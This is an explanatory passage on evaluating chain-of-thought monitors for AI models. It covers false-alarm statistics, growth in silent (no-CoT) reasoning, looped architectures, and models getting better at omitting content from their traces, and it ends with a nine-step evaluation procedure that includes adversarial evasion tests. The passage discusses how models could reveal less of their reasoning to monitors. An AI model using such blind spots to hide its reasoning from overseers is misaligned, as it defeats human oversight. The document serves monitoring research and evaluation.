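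The evaluator would need about 3,750 good transcripts to be 95% confident that the monitor's true false-alarm rate was below 0.08%, even if it raised no false alarms on any of them. A test set of a few hundred is too small to distinguish an excellent monitor from one that would raise more false alarms than its reviewers could handle.

The 80% monitor could still be useful. About 1 in 4,500 of the transcripts it doesn't flag is bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all transcripts. The transcripts it flags could also go through a second automated check, such as a follow-up question, before a person sees them. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, it would pass on 64 bad transcripts and 999 good ones, so 6% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two language models reading the same text will probably share many mistakes, which would make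 the improvement smaller.

### Can the model do the task without writing?

Evaluators need to know whether a model could do a task without its trace, because the argument that the model needs the trace as working memory applies only to tasks it can't do silently. The question doesn't arise for a surrogate, which plays no part in the model's computation. No-CoT capability is the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve without writing any reasoning. Evaluators measure it by making the model answer immediately, and they usually express a problem's difficulty as the time a person would need to solve it.

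In June 2026, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated how fast models' ability to complete tasks without chain-of-thought is growing. According to the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026), it found that on a set of 43 benchmarks, leading models such as GPT-5.5 were right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes.

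Redwood Research found that the length of task models can complete without writing out their reasoning doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Earlier work by Kwa and colleagues found that when models can write out their reasoning, the length of software task they can complete had been doubling about every 182 days. Most of the progress since GPT-4 had therefore come from reasoning that a monitor could read. Redwood's 95% confidence interval for the overall doubling time is wide, but even the slowest rate in it implies almost ten minutes of silent reasoning by 2030.

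AISI has since found a much larger jump. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in AISI's tests had managed would take about six minutes. That increase is about 2.7 doublings, which would be two to three years of progress at Redwood's rates. The two studies used different problems and the human times are estimates, so the 40-minute result can't simply be added to Redwood's graph. But the comparison between Astra and earlier models comes from AISI's own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in their technical report for AISI, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

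One cause is ordinary progress in pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that no-CoT reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each of the $N$ tokens in a text, given the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Pretraining works by lowering this number, so a developer can't avoid the effect just by keeping graders away from the traces. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that every leading developer should publish how its models' no-CoT capability changes with perplexity,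 as OpenAI has done.

Some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times before producing a token. Each extra pass lets the model do more sequential computation without writing any text. The argument from working memory relies on ordinary transformers lacking this ability.

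These results narrow the necessity argument to tasks that are too long for a model to do silently. On those, the model still has to write something down, but it may write less. If a problem would take a person ten hours, a model that can silently do only six minutes of that work at a time would need to record about 100 intermediate results, while one that can do 40 minutes would need to record only about 15. A monitor would then have fewer chances to notice that something was wrong.

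That calculation exaggerates the danger if the stretches of unwritten reasoning are unreliable. Under Redwood's definition, a model succeeds only half the time at its limit, and the chance of 15 such successes in a row is about 1 in 33,000. To finish the task reliably, the model would have to write down its results more often. Maths problems may also be a poor guide to how well a model can plan something harmful without writing out its reasoning. Models often write out reasoning they could leave out, so a monitor may miss less than a model's no-CoT capability would allow.

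In its November study, OpenAI also measured CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning trace. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, although its March tests had found the opposite for reinforcement learning. The November finding suggests that models may get better at hiding their reasoning with more training. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out content when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

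OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Its December 2025 finding was less pessimistic, but that study measured how much monitors could detect in the models of the time, while the later one measured abilities that could let future models reveal less. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning.

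### An order of procedure

An evaluator who wants to know whether a monitor is good enough for a particular use could proceed as follows.

1. Name the property to detect, the text the monitor will see and what will happen after a flag. A monitor that reads summaries needs its own test, even if the raw traces have already done well.
2. Measure whether the model can do the relevant task without writing. If it can, a clean trace is weak evidence that nothing happened, and the monitor will have to rely more on actions.
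3. Collect cases in which the property is known, using interventions, tasks with few solutions and measurable outcomes. Run each intervention many times with and without the change, and use separate runs for choosing the problems and scoring the monitor. Don't tell the monitor which cue to look for.
4. Mix the test transcripts with real ones and ask a capable judge to tell them apart. If it can, make the tests more realistic before trusting the scores.
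5. Run the monitor on actions alone, on the trace alone and on both. The difference shows how much the trace contributes. Davies and Bearman include this uplift among four indicators that they want developers to publish, along with the monitor's detection performance and the naturalness and faithfulness of the traces. They found that no developer publishes all four.
6. Report detections and false alarms separately, and work out the share of correct flags for a realistic rate of misbehaviour. If that rate is unknown, do the calculation for several.
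7. Repeat the tests with the model trying to evade the monitor. OpenAI reports the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra under both ordinary and adversarial conditions, and includes an outside evaluation by AISI.
8. Repeat all of this for each new version of the model, and whenever training may have put pressure on the traces. A score from an earlier version can't show whether the new one has learned to write less about what it is doing.
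9. Check the results against evidence that doesn't come from the model's own writing.

For the last step, some tools produce a written description from the numbers a model computes internally at some point in a run. This description could reveal a plan that the trace leaves out. But like a trace, it can be plausible and wrong, so it also needs to be tested on planted causes.

The translation tool helps only if it catches bad runs that the trace monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches 80 of 100 bad runs and the tool catches 50. Together they might catch all 100, or only 80 if the tool finds nothing new. The evaluator should count how many of the 20 missed runs the tool catches and how many false alarms it adds. If each wrongly flags 10% of good runs and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag 19%.

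Methods that examine a model's internal state are a promising backup, but they are not yet mature enough to make up for weaker monitoring elsewhere. Developers are starting to use simple ones, such as probes, in production, while more advanced ones are still experimental. For now, a worrying translation of the internal state is a good reason to investigate a run even if its trace looks clean, but a reassuring translation shouldn't override concerns about the trace or the model's actions.
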